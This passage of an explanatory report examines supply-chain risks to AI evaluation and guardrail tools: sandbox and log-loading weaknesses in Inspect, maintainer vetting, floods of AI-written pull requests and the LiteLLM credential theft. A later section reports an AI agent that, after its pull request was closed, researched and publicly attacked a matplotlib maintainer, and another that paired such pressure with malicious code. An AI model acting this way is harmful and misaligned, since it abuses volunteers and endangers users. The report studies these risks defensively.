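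gVisor also bans C code from the finished program. Any file that uses Go's "unsafe" package, which bypasses the language's protections against memory errors, must have a name ending in "_unsafe.go". Reviewers therefore know which files need the closest reading. Neither rule depends on who the contributor is, and both would work equally well on a change from a trusted colleague or from an AI system.

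Tests are weaker evidence. Firecracker's guide requires every change to pass them and increase test coverage, but someone who adds a backdoor can write good tests for everything else. The LM Evaluation Harness asks contributors to run each new evaluation task on a public model and compare the score with published results. This should catch a badly broken scorer, but it would probably miss one that misgraded a handful of dangerous answers, because the total would barely change.

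A published security policy helps after somebody has found bad code, whether an attacker planted it or a maintainer made a mistake. gVisor's policy explains how to report a flaw privately and how its Security Response Team, made up of maintainers, decides when to disclose it.

### Code that arrives without a pull request

These rules apply only to changes in a project's main repository. They would not have stopped someone from using stolen publishing rights to release a malicious version of Guardrails AI in 2026, and they don't cover the add-ons, data and settings that users combine with the main program.

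Guardrails AI is built around add-ons called validators, each of which checks for one thing, such as banned words or mentions of a competitor. Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* listed 65 of them in June 2026. Outsiders can contribute their own. Guardrails AI's *Create a new Validator and submit to the Hub* provides a command for simple validators and, for more complex ones, a template followed by registration on the Hub's website. In July 2026, PyPI had many validators as separate packages under the Guardrails organization, so pinning the main library doesn't necessarily pin the validators.

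These validators also reach users of NeMo Guardrails, which can load any validator on the Hub, according to NVIDIA's *GuardrailsAI Integration*. A company might choose NeMo Guardrails because it trusts NVIDIA's reviewers, then filter its messages with a validator that none of those reviewers has read.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a critical flaw in how Guardrails AI installed validators, up to version 0.6.7, and rates it 9.8 out of 10. Installing a validator could run a script that the Hub's record of that validator pointed to. Even with this flaw repaired, anyone who uses a validator runs its author's code, so they still have to decide whether to trust the author.

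Inspect accepts extensions from other Python packages. According to UK AISI's documentation, these can add scoring methods, connections to new models, storage for logs and new environments for running an agent's tools. The last kind can replace the sandbox, and if its barrier is weak, the evaluation's will be too, however carefully Inspect's maintainers reviewed their own code. Most of Inspect's ready-made tests are in a separate repository, Inspect Evals, which has its own rules in its *Technical Contribution Guide*.

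Part of Inspect's own interface also comes from another repository, which Inspect includes as a submodule, a link to one exact commit. This pins the code, but a reviewer who approves a move to a newer commit has to look in the other repository to see what changed.

In about September 2025, Inspect's publishing workflow took its publishing tool from a branch called "release/v1" instead of an exact commit, according to Ecosyste.ms. The Python developers who maintain that tool could therefore change what ran during an Inspect release without submitting anything to Inspect. They are probably trustworthy, but anyone who stole their credentials could have done the same. Pinning the tool to a commit would prevent this, but Inspect's maintainers would have more updates to review.

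Removing a dependency avoids the need to trust its contributors. In December 2025, EleutherAI took transformers and torch, two large libraries for running models, out of the basic installation of the LM Evaluation Harness. People who test models through a company's online service don't need these libraries and no longer have to trust everyone who contributes to them, but people who run models on their own machines still do.

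### Datasets, container images and logs

A dataset can be plain text, or it can come with a loading script that downloads and organizes the data. The script's author is then running code on the evaluator's machine. Plain text is safer for the machine but can still make the results wrong, since anyone who edits an answer key alters the scores.

Inspect can also load a complete task from a repository on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. A settings file in that repository selects the dataset and sets options for the solver and scorer. The repository's owner therefore influences what the test measures and can change the file later without asking Inspect's maintainers.

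Many agent evaluations need a container image, a package of files and programs from which the sandbox starts. Whoever built the image chose what runs inside. Even a malicious image should do little harm in a properly closed sandbox, which has to contain an unpredictable AI agent anyway. The danger is in the connections between the container and the researcher's machine.

UK AISI narrowed several of these connections for Docker, a widely used container system, in October 2026, according to UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026):

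- On October 14, Inspect began to block containers from writing to folders on the host machine by default. Researchers can still allow this with an option marked unsafe.
- A day later, it stopped unpacking archives that the agent controls on the host when it reads a file from the container. Such an archive could previously have filled the host's disk.
- On October 28, it began to read files with the container's ordinary user rights instead of special privileges. The old method could have exposed a protected file if a program in the sandbox had replaced a log with a link to that file.

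The last change breaks some existing evaluations and extensions, and the institute called it "deliberate security tightening". Researchers who relied on the old behavior have to adapt their code or stay on an older version without the fix.

Log files are the least obvious route for outside code. Inspect writes one for every evaluation, with the model's answers, the scores and the settings. A researcher might send a log to a colleague who wants to check a surprising result, and the colleague would naturally think of it as just a record of a past evaluation.

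An Inspect log names the task file, solver and scorers, and Inspect uses these names to repeat an interrupted evaluation. In *Log Files*, the UK AI Security Institute warned in November 2026 that a retry runs the code or uses the Hugging Face repository named in the log. A retry also uses the log's model connection and sandbox settings. The institute advises, "Only retry logs you trust."

Until late October, several more innocent actions could also load code that a log named. The institute changed them over ten days:

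| Date in 2026 | What a log could no longer do |
|---|---|
| October 21 | Choose the sandbox when a researcher resumes a set of evaluations |
| October 28 | Make Inspect import files or start models when someone recalculates, edits or recovers results |
| October 31 | Make Inspect import a scorer file when someone grades the log again, or start a model's connection software when someone looks up information about that model |

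These fixes bring Inspect closer to what its users probably expected. Someone who opens a log to correct one score has no reason to wonder whose code will run as a result. Since October 31, the command for regrading a log has also printed what it loads from the log, so a careful user can spot an unfamiliar name. The change log lists no attack as the reason for any of these fixes.

Retrying can't be made safe in the same way, because Inspect has to load the task's code to repeat the task. A warning in the documentation helps only researchers who read it. They could reduce the risk further by retrying other people's logs only on a machine that holds no valuable keys.

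### How these gates compare with Debian's and the kernel's

The published rules for reviewing a single change are about as strict as the older projects' practices, and sometimes stricter. gVisor and NeMo Guardrails both have a maintainer read an outside contributor's code, as the kernel does. Firecracker requires two approvals, which is much stricter than Debian, where full developers can publish an update that nobody else has read.

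Debian puts most of its effort into vetting people before they get that right. gVisor's process for becoming a maintainer is similar in that it also requires six months of work, a nomination and a decision by existing members. The main difference is that Debian checks people's identities, while neither gVisor's governance document nor any of the five contribution guides describes doing so. Jia Tan would probably have met gVisor's written requirements, because they concern the quality of a person's work and how well that person gets on with the team.

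Tan would still have had to win a vote, and in November 2026 everyone with an active vote at gVisor worked for the same organization. The project gives each employer one vote on new maintainers, however many of its staff are on the team. According to the governance document, the rule currently makes no practical difference. The maintainers adopted it early so it would be in place when people from other organizations joined.

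Employment also seems to matter a lot in becoming a Firecracker maintainer. On June 8, 2026, Bertholom (2026), in *docs*, asked to join the public list of maintainers, giving the reason "New member of the team". The request carried an amazon.com address, and another developer merged it the same day. The only visible discussion was about the format of the commit message. Colleagues may well have discussed the appointment inside Amazon, and one case can't show how Firecracker chooses all its maintainers. But a volunteer from outside the company could hardly have joined on those grounds.

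Inspect is harder to classify. In November 2024 its creator led the project as a staff engineer at the institute, according to *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024). By about September 2025, two accounts in Allaire's name had opened 655 of the project's 1,613 pull requests, or about 41%. A third account had opened another 345. Several of the remaining 152 authors had account names suggesting that they worked for the institute or its government department. At that stage, a user of Inspect was mostly trusting a small group of people, many of whom apparently worked for the government.

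By June 2026, UK AISI described Allaire as a founder at Meridian Labs, and a METR employee reported that METR was actively contributing to Inspect. So government hiring checks can no longer have covered everyone who writes important parts of the code. Projects in this position have to decide whether someone's rights should end when their job does. gVisor lets maintainers keep their role if they change employers. That seems fair to people who have earned the role, but the original employer's checks become less informative over time.

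So gVisor and Firecracker probably vet their maintainers mostly through employment, and Inspect probably did much of its vetting that way in its early years. The published rules for the other three projects don't show whether they do the same.

This kind of vetting gives an employer advantages that Collin lacked. An employer normally knows a person's legal identity, sees their work every day and can dismiss or sue them. It also pays people to review code, and strangers on a mailing list will find it much harder to pressure a salaried team into promoting someone. But the vetting isn't reliable enough to replace review. North Korean workers have passed employers' checks, and SushiSwap's attacker was a contractor.

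Outsiders also can't inspect a company's hiring records the way they can look up which developers signed a Debian member's key. A research group that runs gVisor therefore has to trust the employer's judgment. This may add little risk for groups that already depend on that company for their computers and models, but it's a larger step for an evaluator that is supposed to be independent of the companies whose models it tests.

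gVisor's governance document treats dominance by one organization as a reason to consider changing its rules, and advises maintainers to prefer candidates from less represented employers when they are otherwise equal. An outsider would bring a more independent pair of eyes. They would also be the first maintainer whose identity the others couldn't take for granted from a shared employer, so that appointment would be a good time to borrow Debian's identity check.

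## AI-written contributions and the rules maintainers made for them

An identity check affects only the few people about to get a maintainer's rights. A more immediate problem for many maintainers in 2025 and 2026 was that strangers who hadn't asked for those rights used AI tools to send more changes than anyone could read. Some of these changes were AI-assisted, meaning that a person submitted them and answered for them. Others were AI-authored, meaning that an AI system wrote them, and sometimes submitted them, with little or no human review. The maintainer sees only the finished pull request and often can't tell which kind it is.

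### Effort as a filter

Newcomers once had to understand a program, change it and explain the change before a maintainer saw anything. In *Vouch*, Mitchell Hashimoto (writing as mitchellh, 2026) recalls that for more than 20 years this effort kept out enough bad contributions for his own projects and most others. Nobody had designed it as a security measure, and it also kept out some good people. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* points out that many projects had worked hard to lower the barrier.

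Reviewers could also learn something about an author from the effort behind a contribution. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source system for querying data, used to think that anyone who had learned the code and the project's process deserved a careful reply. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The monthly number of first-time contributors more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Lamb thinks most of the new contributors mean well, but that their pull requests probably came from short prompts and had little human review.

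A patch that looks competent is now weaker evidence that its author is competent. Paolo Bonzini, a developer of QEMU (a program that simulates computers), explains that AI makes a patch easier to write but no easier to understand, and perhaps harder, because a reviewer "can no longer assume that the submitter has reasoned through every line" (Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*).

AI-written contributions weaken the usual way of earning trust, which is to do small, useful jobs for a while. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes how someone can ask an AI model to list interesting projects, find problems in them and send the fixes, without ever using the software. Neil suspects that many people do this to impress employers. An attacker could build a respectable history the same way, without the two years of work that Jia Tan put in.

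### How many changes agents write, and what happens to them

GitHub reports in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026. It presents the increase as a sign that creating changes now takes less effort than reviewing them. The figures cover all merged pull requests, so they don't show how many came from AI.

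Individual maintainers can sometimes estimate the share of AI-written contributions to their own projects. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) puts it at about 80% for SwiftTerm, a library for building text terminals. This is one person's impression of one project, and the figure includes contributors who used AI only a little.

Most of the systematic evidence comes from AIDev, a collection of pull requests by five coding agents that researchers gathered from GitHub in 2025. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 of them and found that projects had merged 71.48%. The rejected pull requests tended to be larger and to fail more automatic tests. OpenAI's Codex wrote nearly two-thirds of the sample, so its results dominate the average. Projects merged only 43.04% of the pull requests from GitHub's Copilot. *A Task-Level Evaluation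 of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found a similar gap when it averaged across task types, with merge rates of 83% for Codex and 45% for Copilot.

A merge rate of 71% sounds reassuring, but it doesn't mean that maintainers accept 71% of what strangers send them. Often the person who runs the agent also owns the project. One example in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make programs faster, is a personal portfolio site whose owner merged Copilot's fix after 18 minutes without a comment. That study found that a project's past decisions predicted the outcome well:

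| Share of earlier agent pull requests the project had merged | Performance fixes studied | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | 165 | 33% |
| Between 40% and 90% | 521 | 57% |
| More than 90% | 255 | 84% |

The same agent also did better in projects that had merged its work before. Projects merged 37% of fixes from an agent that was new to them and 70% from one whose work they had merged at least 20 times. Agents may earn trust much as people do, but it is equally possible that some owners merge nearly everything their agents write.

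Comparisons between agents and people are more informative when they hold the project constant. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes two comparisons. In the first, popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than humans'. In the second, maintainers merged pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Code less often than other pull requests by the same people in the same projects. The second comparison is probably fairer because it removes most differences between the people involved.

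A rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started from 11,048 closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), kept the 9,799 that a human had reviewed, and inspected 717 by hand. It concluded that outcomes alone are a poor measure of what AI agents can do, because people often fix a change before merging it or reject it for reasons unrelated to its quality. Research cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejections.

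The same survey of earlier work contains a more worrying figure, that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. Some of these are surely trivial changes to personal projects, and an owner may read code without leaving a comment. But if even a small share were merged unread into packages that others install, their users were relying on a review that never happened.

Nobody seems to have directly timed how long maintainers spend on review, but Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) offer indirect evidence in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* They sampled 326 failed pull requests from a set of 8,106 that tried to fix something, and spent about 100 hours sorting them by cause. That is roughly 18 minutes per pull request for people with no responsibility for the software to work out why a change had already failed.

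*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) covers only pull requests that maintainers had flagged as "slop", or low-value AI output. The number rose from mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged these pull requests and typically closed them within three days. Contributors had disclosed their use of AI in 14% of cases. The sample can't show how common bad AI contributions are, since it leaves out any that maintainers didn't notice or label. The number may also have peaked in May only because maintainers got tired of labeling.

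All these numbers go out of date quickly, because agents have improved a great deal since 2025. De Icaza reports that AI-written fixes for SwiftTerm went from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. A roughly right change can take longer to review than a bad one, because the reviewer has to read it closely to find the remaining errors.

### An invented example of the review load

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect on security. Suppose a project has 20 hours of reviewing time a week and receives 20 serious pull requests, so each gets an hour. AI tools then increase the total to 200 by adding 180 careless ones. The maintainers could divide their time equally. They could also spend three minutes on each pull request to pick out the serious ones, and they could cap how many each person may have open, which in this example reduces the total to 80.

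| Situation | Submissions | Hours spent sorting | Changes read in full | Minutes for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Ten times as many, equal time | 200 | 0 | 200 | 6 |
| Quick sorting first | 200 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Quick sorting and a cap | 80 | 4 | 20 | 48 |

Sorting and a cap recover most of the lost time. But the example assumes that maintainers never misjudge a submission in three minutes, and in practice they would sometimes turn away a good newcomer who wrote a clumsy description. A careful attacker's change would look serious and pass the sorting. Maintainers would then spend 30 or 48 minutes on it instead of 60, so the flood helps the attacker even if the attacker never uses AI.

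### Prohibition

Some projects banned or restricted AI-written code. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned it in 2024, though the ban doesn't cover the outside software it packages. NetBSD, another free operating system, decided the same year to treat such code as legally tainted and require written approval from its core team. *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), a developer's February message to Debian's mailing list, quotes a call for Debian to follow Gentoo's example for the sake of copyright and stability.

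QEMU's ban had the most careful legal reasoning. Contributors sign the same certificate as kernel developers, which states that they have the right to submit their code. QEMU's *Code provenance* argued that nobody could honestly sign it for AI output, because the output's copyright status was unsettled and models train on large amounts of material under incompatible licenses. The project would therefore decline any contribution it knew or suspected was AI-generated. Developers could still use AI for research or debugging.

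The best argument for a ban, stronger than the copyright one, is that newcomers who depend on AI don't become maintainers. According to a proposed Debian ban, they don't learn how the project works, so they can never replace an experienced developer who burns out. A project that spends its reviewing time on them gets only patches. A ban also gives reviewers a quick reason to close a pull request.

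Bans on AI-written contributions are hard to enforce. The same Debian proposal was, by its own description, a statement of intent that relied on people's good faith. A contributor who doesn't want to comply can say nothing, as most contributors in Vanderose's sample did. Maintainers then have to guess, and some had given no better reason than that a change looked like AI to them. This is a serious weakness for a security-minded project, because an attacker can get around a ban with a single lie.

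By May 2026 QEMU's own developers were having doubts about the ban. Bonzini proposed replacing it with limited permission, arguing that AI tools had improved and that projects which accepted AI-assisted work had not run into serious legal trouble. Contributors would be allowed to use AI for mechanical changes, documentation, tests and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. They would need a maintainer's agreement for anything else, and would have to add a line stating what they had used AI for. Bonzini wanted to allow AI only where QEMU could easily remove the result if a copyright problem came up.

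Another QEMU developer, Peter Maydell, found this inconsistent and asked why a single maintainer should be able to make exceptions if the purpose was to limit legal damage to the whole project. He was least comfortable with AI-written documentation, since code at least has to compile and pass tests. A colleague replied that AI is a great help to people who don't write English well. At the end of May the developers were still discussing the change, and the old ban had not been replaced.

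Maintainers of an evaluation harness couldn't safely adopt QEMU's list of permitted AI contributions. AI-written tests are safe in QEMU because users never run them, but people use an evaluation harness to run its tests. A 20-line fix to a scorer could change the result of every evaluation that uses it.

### Debian's vote

Debian held a formal vote on the subject from August 15 to 28, 2026, after months of argument. Developers ranked eight proposals and "none of the above", and the winner had to beat each of the others in a direct comparison. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) gives the results for all of them:

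| Proposal, in brief | Preferred to "none of the above" | "None of the above" preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI contributions in the Social Contract | 144 | 257 |
| Allow them with conditions, including disclosure | 267 | 139 |
| Reject AI as far as practical | 176 | 230 |
| Accept them for Debian's own work, marked as such | 259 | 146 |
| **Responsible use, with disclosure encouraged (winner)** | **281** | **126** |
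| Avoid AI where practical, with disclosure encouraged | 276 | 133 |
| Disallow AI output, but allow AI for research and analysis | 213 | 192 |
| Avoid AI because of its effect on the climate | 225 | 176 |

Under the winning text, Debian neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Contributors must understand, review and test what they submit, and they remain responsible for it. They should seek agreement before sending automated changes that affect many packages, and a person must oversee any such process. The closest competing proposal, which had a longer list of conditions, lost to the winner by 148 votes to 203.

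The ban needed a three-to-one majority because it would have changed the Social Contract, and it fell well short of even a simple majority. However, a slight majority would have accepted the milder rule against AI output if nothing better were available. The resolution describes the project's position at the time and allows that position to change without another vote, so the question may well come up again.

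Debian's choice fits its habit of examining developers closely and then trusting them. A rule that relies on individual judgment makes sense for people who have passed that examination, but it gives a sponsor much less help with a newcomer whose packages may show only that the newcomer has access to a good AI model.

### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

The Linux kernel's developers allow AI-assisted patches under certain conditions. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed at their 2025 Maintainers Summit that a human must be responsible for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose the tools they used. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the agreement, promised to document it but not to enforce it. Linus Torvalds merged the documentation changes on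 February 10, 2026, according to the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*.

The rule on responsibility bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify where code came from. The person who adds it must review all the AI-generated code and takes full responsibility for it. Under the original policy, contributions were also supposed to include an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model.

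Developers soon disagreed about the tag. Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, argued that naming the model gave software companies free advertising and reviewers little information. He proposed the plain wording "Assisted-by: LLM" (a large language model, the kind of AI that writes code). Corbet (2026) circulated that version in July in *coding-assistants* and noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before accepting them.

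Others wanted to drop the requirement. In the discussion of a patch titled *Documentation*, the proposer called the data flawed and its purpose unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman objected that he already found the tag useful. He wanted to know when someone had used AI so he could review the patch accordingly, and he said contributors who lied about it were responsible for doing so.

A disclosure rule is fair to people who use AI well, and it creates a record that maintainers can search if a particular kind of mistake turns up later. Such a record was valuable in 2021, when volunteers had to find and recheck 435 commits from one university. But contributors have a reason not to disclose AI use, because an honest contributor waits longer than a dishonest one if reviewers treat tagged patches with more suspicion. In another exchange, *coding-assistants*, a developer hoped that most people who knew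 the rule would still obey it. Another participant expected that newcomers would eventually start with no trust and have to build it, which "sucks but this issue is simply existential for open source."

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page included the simplified tag in September 2026. By early November the whole attribution section had been removed, although the page still referred readers to separate guidelines on generated content. The page kept the rule about human responsibility and a detailed procedure for using AI to find bugs. Under that procedure, the assistant has to try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, write and test a fix, and report what it couldn't check, and it must never send anything itself.

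This procedure may help reviewers more than the tag did. A maintainer can run a reproducer to check whether the bug is real, regardless of who or what found it. A sign-off, like a tag, depends on the contributor's honesty. It is useful mainly because it gives maintainers a named person to hold responsible, if the name is genuine.

### How Vouch works

Hashimoto released Vouch in February 2026 for projects that would prefer to judge people before reading their code. He built it for Ghostty, his terminal program, after a similar system in another project called Pi. Any project can adopt it and set its own rules. In the standard arrangement on GitHub, it works like this:

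1. A newcomer opens an issue, introduces themselves and describes what they would like to contribute. For Hashimoto's own projects this is enough, according to the Vouch FAQ quoted in It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*.
2. A collaborator replies with the word "vouch". It's FOSS reported that only people with write access could do this. By mid-February the default also included people with GitHub's "triage" role, who can sort issues but can't change code. A project can also name other people as managers of the list.
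3. An automated script adds the newcomer's account name to a text file called VOUCHED.td in the project's own repository, where anyone can read it.
4. When somebody opens a pull request, another script looks for their name in the file. If the name is missing, the script can close the pull request automatically. Collaborators with write access and accounts registered as bots skip the check.
5. If a contributor behaves badly, a collaborator can reply "denounce", with a reason if they wish. The script then puts a minus sign before the name, and the project can block that person.

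A vouched contributor can't vouch for anyone else or merge anything, and reviewers still have to approve each change. This makes a single project's list much simpler than the kernel's web of trust, where trust passes from Alice through Bruno to Dana. It also requires much less evidence than Bruno's passport check, since a Vouch collaborator may vouch for someone after reading two friendly paragraphs, which an AI model can write in a few seconds.

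Carelessly vouching for someone therefore does little harm within one project. An undeserving newcomer gets into the review queue and wastes some of the reviewers' time until somebody denounces them. Vouch sets no penalty for the person who vouched. The file also has no separate place for that person's name, so finding out who admitted an account requires looking through the project's history.

The risk grows when projects share their lists. A project can set Vouch to read other projects' lists, so that anyone vouched for there is automatically acceptable in its own. At the launch, Hashimoto, again as mitchellh, hoped this would create a web of trust in which one project's decisions have "ripple effects" in others. If a maintainer of a small project vouches for an attacker after a quick chat, every project that imports the list accepts the attacker too. None of those projects' maintainers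 has spoken to the attacker, and some may assume that another project checked more than it did. A mistaken or spiteful denouncement can spread the same way and shut an honest person out of many projects.

rosslazer built on the idea in *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, which describes a program that collects the lists from across GitHub and scores each user, giving more weight to vouches from popular projects. The next step was to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically. Someone who wanted a high score would then only have to persuade one or two busy maintainers of popular projects, or buy an account that already had a high score.

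GitHub compares Vouch to older systems such as Advogato, a programmers' website that calculated trust from its members' endorsements. Such a calculation can be designed to limit how many hostile accounts a few bad endorsements can admit. Simply combining several lists sets no such limit, because one careless or bribed collaborator can add any number of names. A project that wants to share lists could reduce the danger by importing only denouncements, or by treating an imported vouch as permission to submit a first small change.

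Vouch stops people who won't even introduce themselves, which is mainly what Hashimoto wanted. It is unlikely to stop someone like Jia Tan, who was helpful from the start and would have been easy to vouch for.

### Limits on outside pull requests

The same month, GitHub gave projects a blunter option, letting them turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June it also let projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Pull requests opened by someone's AI agent count toward that person's total, but drafts don't. Maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them any other rights.

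DataFusion chose a limit of three. Its maintainers also asked AI agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and became quicker to close pull requests from prolific authors who ignored review comments or pasted in an agent's replies. On some days, automatic tests had been waiting more than seven hours to start, so the project moved outside contributors' tests to their own GitHub accounts, which cut the delay to minutes.

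The argument for capping open pull requests is that it restores a little of the effort contributing used to take. Contributors limited to three open pull requests have to decide which matter most, and nobody has to guess who used AI. A maintainer of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, told GitHub that the limit had made the team want to review again, though GitHub had reason to publish favorable accounts. At DataFusion, the number of open pull requests was still climbing in December, and Lamb didn't expect that to change.

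The cap applies to each project separately, so it doesn't stop an account from sending one change to each of several hundred projects, and a determined person can open more accounts. GitHub said it was looking into the first problem. It was also planning to exempt people automatically based on signals such as an earlier merged pull request or the age of their account. That would save maintainers work, but AI has made it easy to get a pull request merged, and anyone can get an older account by waiting.

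Some projects have gone further. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that Tldraw, a drawing tool, and Flue refuse all outside pull requests and have their own AI agents write the changes. Users can still report what they need, and the maintainers choose the instructions and the model. This almost eliminates the risk of hostile contributors, but outsiders can't build a record of contributing code, so a maintainer who wants to stop has fewer people to turn to, as happened to Lasse Collin.

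Even milder policies affect newcomers more than anyone else, as GitHub admits. Lamb used to give new contributors priority because helping them learn was an investment in the community. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), he announced that he would concentrate on people who use the software. This seems a sensible substitute for effort, because users have a reason to care whether a change works and can usually describe the problem it solves in a way that someone with only a prompt can't.

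These rules do little to stop an attacker whom the project already trusts. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that the new restrictions address the volume of contributions but not the problem of trust. The malicious releases in the xz case, and in the Shai-Hulud worm that spread through JavaScript packages, came from accounts that already had the right to publish. Volume and trust are connected, though, because maintainers who spend all day closing careless pull requests have less time to watch each other's releases.

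### Agents that build a record or put pressure on maintainers

In February 2026 an AI agent sent a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer closed it. The agent then researched him and published an article attacking him. Percival Labs' *Vouch*, the web page for an unrelated product of the same name, describes the attack without naming matplotlib. The page says that no human directed the agent and that it faced no consequences.

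Percival Labs promotes the idea that AI agents need accountability, so it has a reason to tell the story this way. It is also hard for outsiders to establish whether a human directed the attack. The person who set up the agent, gave it an account and chose its instructions could have encouraged the article or been unaware of it. This made little difference to the maintainer, who had made an ordinary decision about a patch and then had to deal with a public attack on his character.

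Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens put similar pressure on Lasse Collin. But an agent can research its target and write a long, personal attack in minutes, and can do the same to a hundred maintainers. In July 2026 an agent combined this kind of pressure with an attempt to get malicious code merged. A project can partly protect its volunteers by sending refusals from the team instead of from one named person.

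There is less evidence of agents patiently building a record. Lamb found accounts that had sent pull requests to more than 20 projects within 30 days, and some that had opened over 500. Neil mentions a contributor whose GitHub account had been almost idle from late 2018 until a couple of weeks before his post. De Icaza came across a copy of SwiftTerm in which someone had apparently set an agent to work on every open issue but never submitted the results. The most likely explanation in all these cases is ambition or curiosity. But the accounts that succeed end up with the long list of small, accepted fixes that an attacker would want, and nobody can tell from the list which fixes a person took responsibility for. An AI bot also played a part in the 2026 attack on Trivy, a security scanner, without needing a record of contributions.

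### What AI reviewers catch

It seems reasonable to let AI review submissions if it has multiplied them, and projects are already doing so. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarizes research finding that bots review pull requests from agents more often than those from people. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had almost 800 open pull requests by late June 2026, and MacManus describes how its maintainers used a team of agents to deal with them. In such "software factories", agents typically reproduce the bug, write and review the fix, and hand it to a human to merge.

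The best-known figure comes from Sashiko, an automated reviewer for the Linux kernel. According to bubbles.town's report of its published results, Sashiko found 53.6% of a set of bugs that had passed human review and needed fixing later. This is impressive if the figure is right. It also fits what volunteers found when they rechecked the university's commits in 2021.

A catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms, however, since a reviewer that objected to every patch would catch every bug. In the invented project above, suppose one of the 200 weekly submissions is malicious, and an AI reviewer flags half of all malicious changes and 10% of honest ones. It would raise about 20 false alarms a week and catch a malicious change only every other week, on average. If each alarm took 15 minutes to check, the maintainers would spend five hours, a quarter of their time, almost entirely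 on honest changes, and would probably soon start to skim the alarms.

Sashiko's result also concerns accidental bugs. A malicious contributor hides the flaw on purpose, and can run the same kind of AI reviewer in private and rewrite the change until the reviewer no longer flags it. Testing a change on human reviewers beforehand is harder. The xz backdoor would have been hard for any reviewer, human or AI, to catch from the repository alone.

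Lamb has seen a more ordinary failure, in which maintainers approve a pull request apparently because a coding agent did, and code quality suffers. He now reviews approved changes before anyone merges them and asks for more explanation. One change to DataFusion began with more than 1,200 altered lines. After several rounds of questions, the project merged a 191-line version that made it easy to see what the change did. In another case, several contributors had each patched one part of the program to suit their own needs, and each patch had produced new wrong answers. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began designing a general solution.

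An AI reviewer may therefore be most useful for raising objections in addition to human review. A maintainer who reads its warnings and still reviews the change loses some time to false alarms but may catch a bug that people would miss. If the maintainer accepts its approval in place of a human's, the project gives an AI system part of a maintainer's authority without any of the checks it would apply to a person. For a sandbox or a scorer, a safer rule would let an AI reviewer delay a change but would not count its approval toward those the change needs.

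## Stolen publishing rights: LiteLLM and Guardrails AI, 2026

Human and AI reviewers can stop only the changes that someone submits. In March and May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of two AI packages, LiteLLM and Guardrails AI, without submitting a change to either project. They had stolen publishing credentials, so PyPI accepted the packages as if the maintainers had uploaded them. LiteLLM lets a program use models from many companies through one interface, so it often runs on machines that hold access keys for several of those companies. Guardrails AI is the guardrail library built around add-on validators.

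### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities that many projects run automatically in their build pipelines. According to *Update* (2026), a statement from Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, attackers exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's pipeline in late February and took a token with broad rights. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, and the attackers kept their access.

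On March 19 the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also tampered with trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub pipelines. Projects usually choose a version of such a component by its tag, a label that the owner can move to a different commit. The attackers moved all but one of trivy-action's version tags to malicious commits. Projects using those tags would run the attackers' code at their next scan without having changed anything, and the scan would still finish normally.

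BoostSecurity, a company that monitors build pipelines, counted over 10,000 GitHub workflows that used trivy-action in its investigation *20 Days Later* (2026). Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs, also built and released the malicious version of the scanner automatically after its tests passed. According to Aqua Security, the malicious scanner was available for a little over three hours and the altered trivy-action for about twelve.

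LiteLLM's pipeline used the security scanner Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in the pipeline's setup. The company didn't pin Trivy to a known version. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read the credentials for publishing. Those credentials were also long-lived, so a thief could copy them and use them later from anywhere. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* places the theft in GitHub's pipeline service, but LiteLLM's executives, who are in a better position to know, say that everything ran on CircleCI, a different service.

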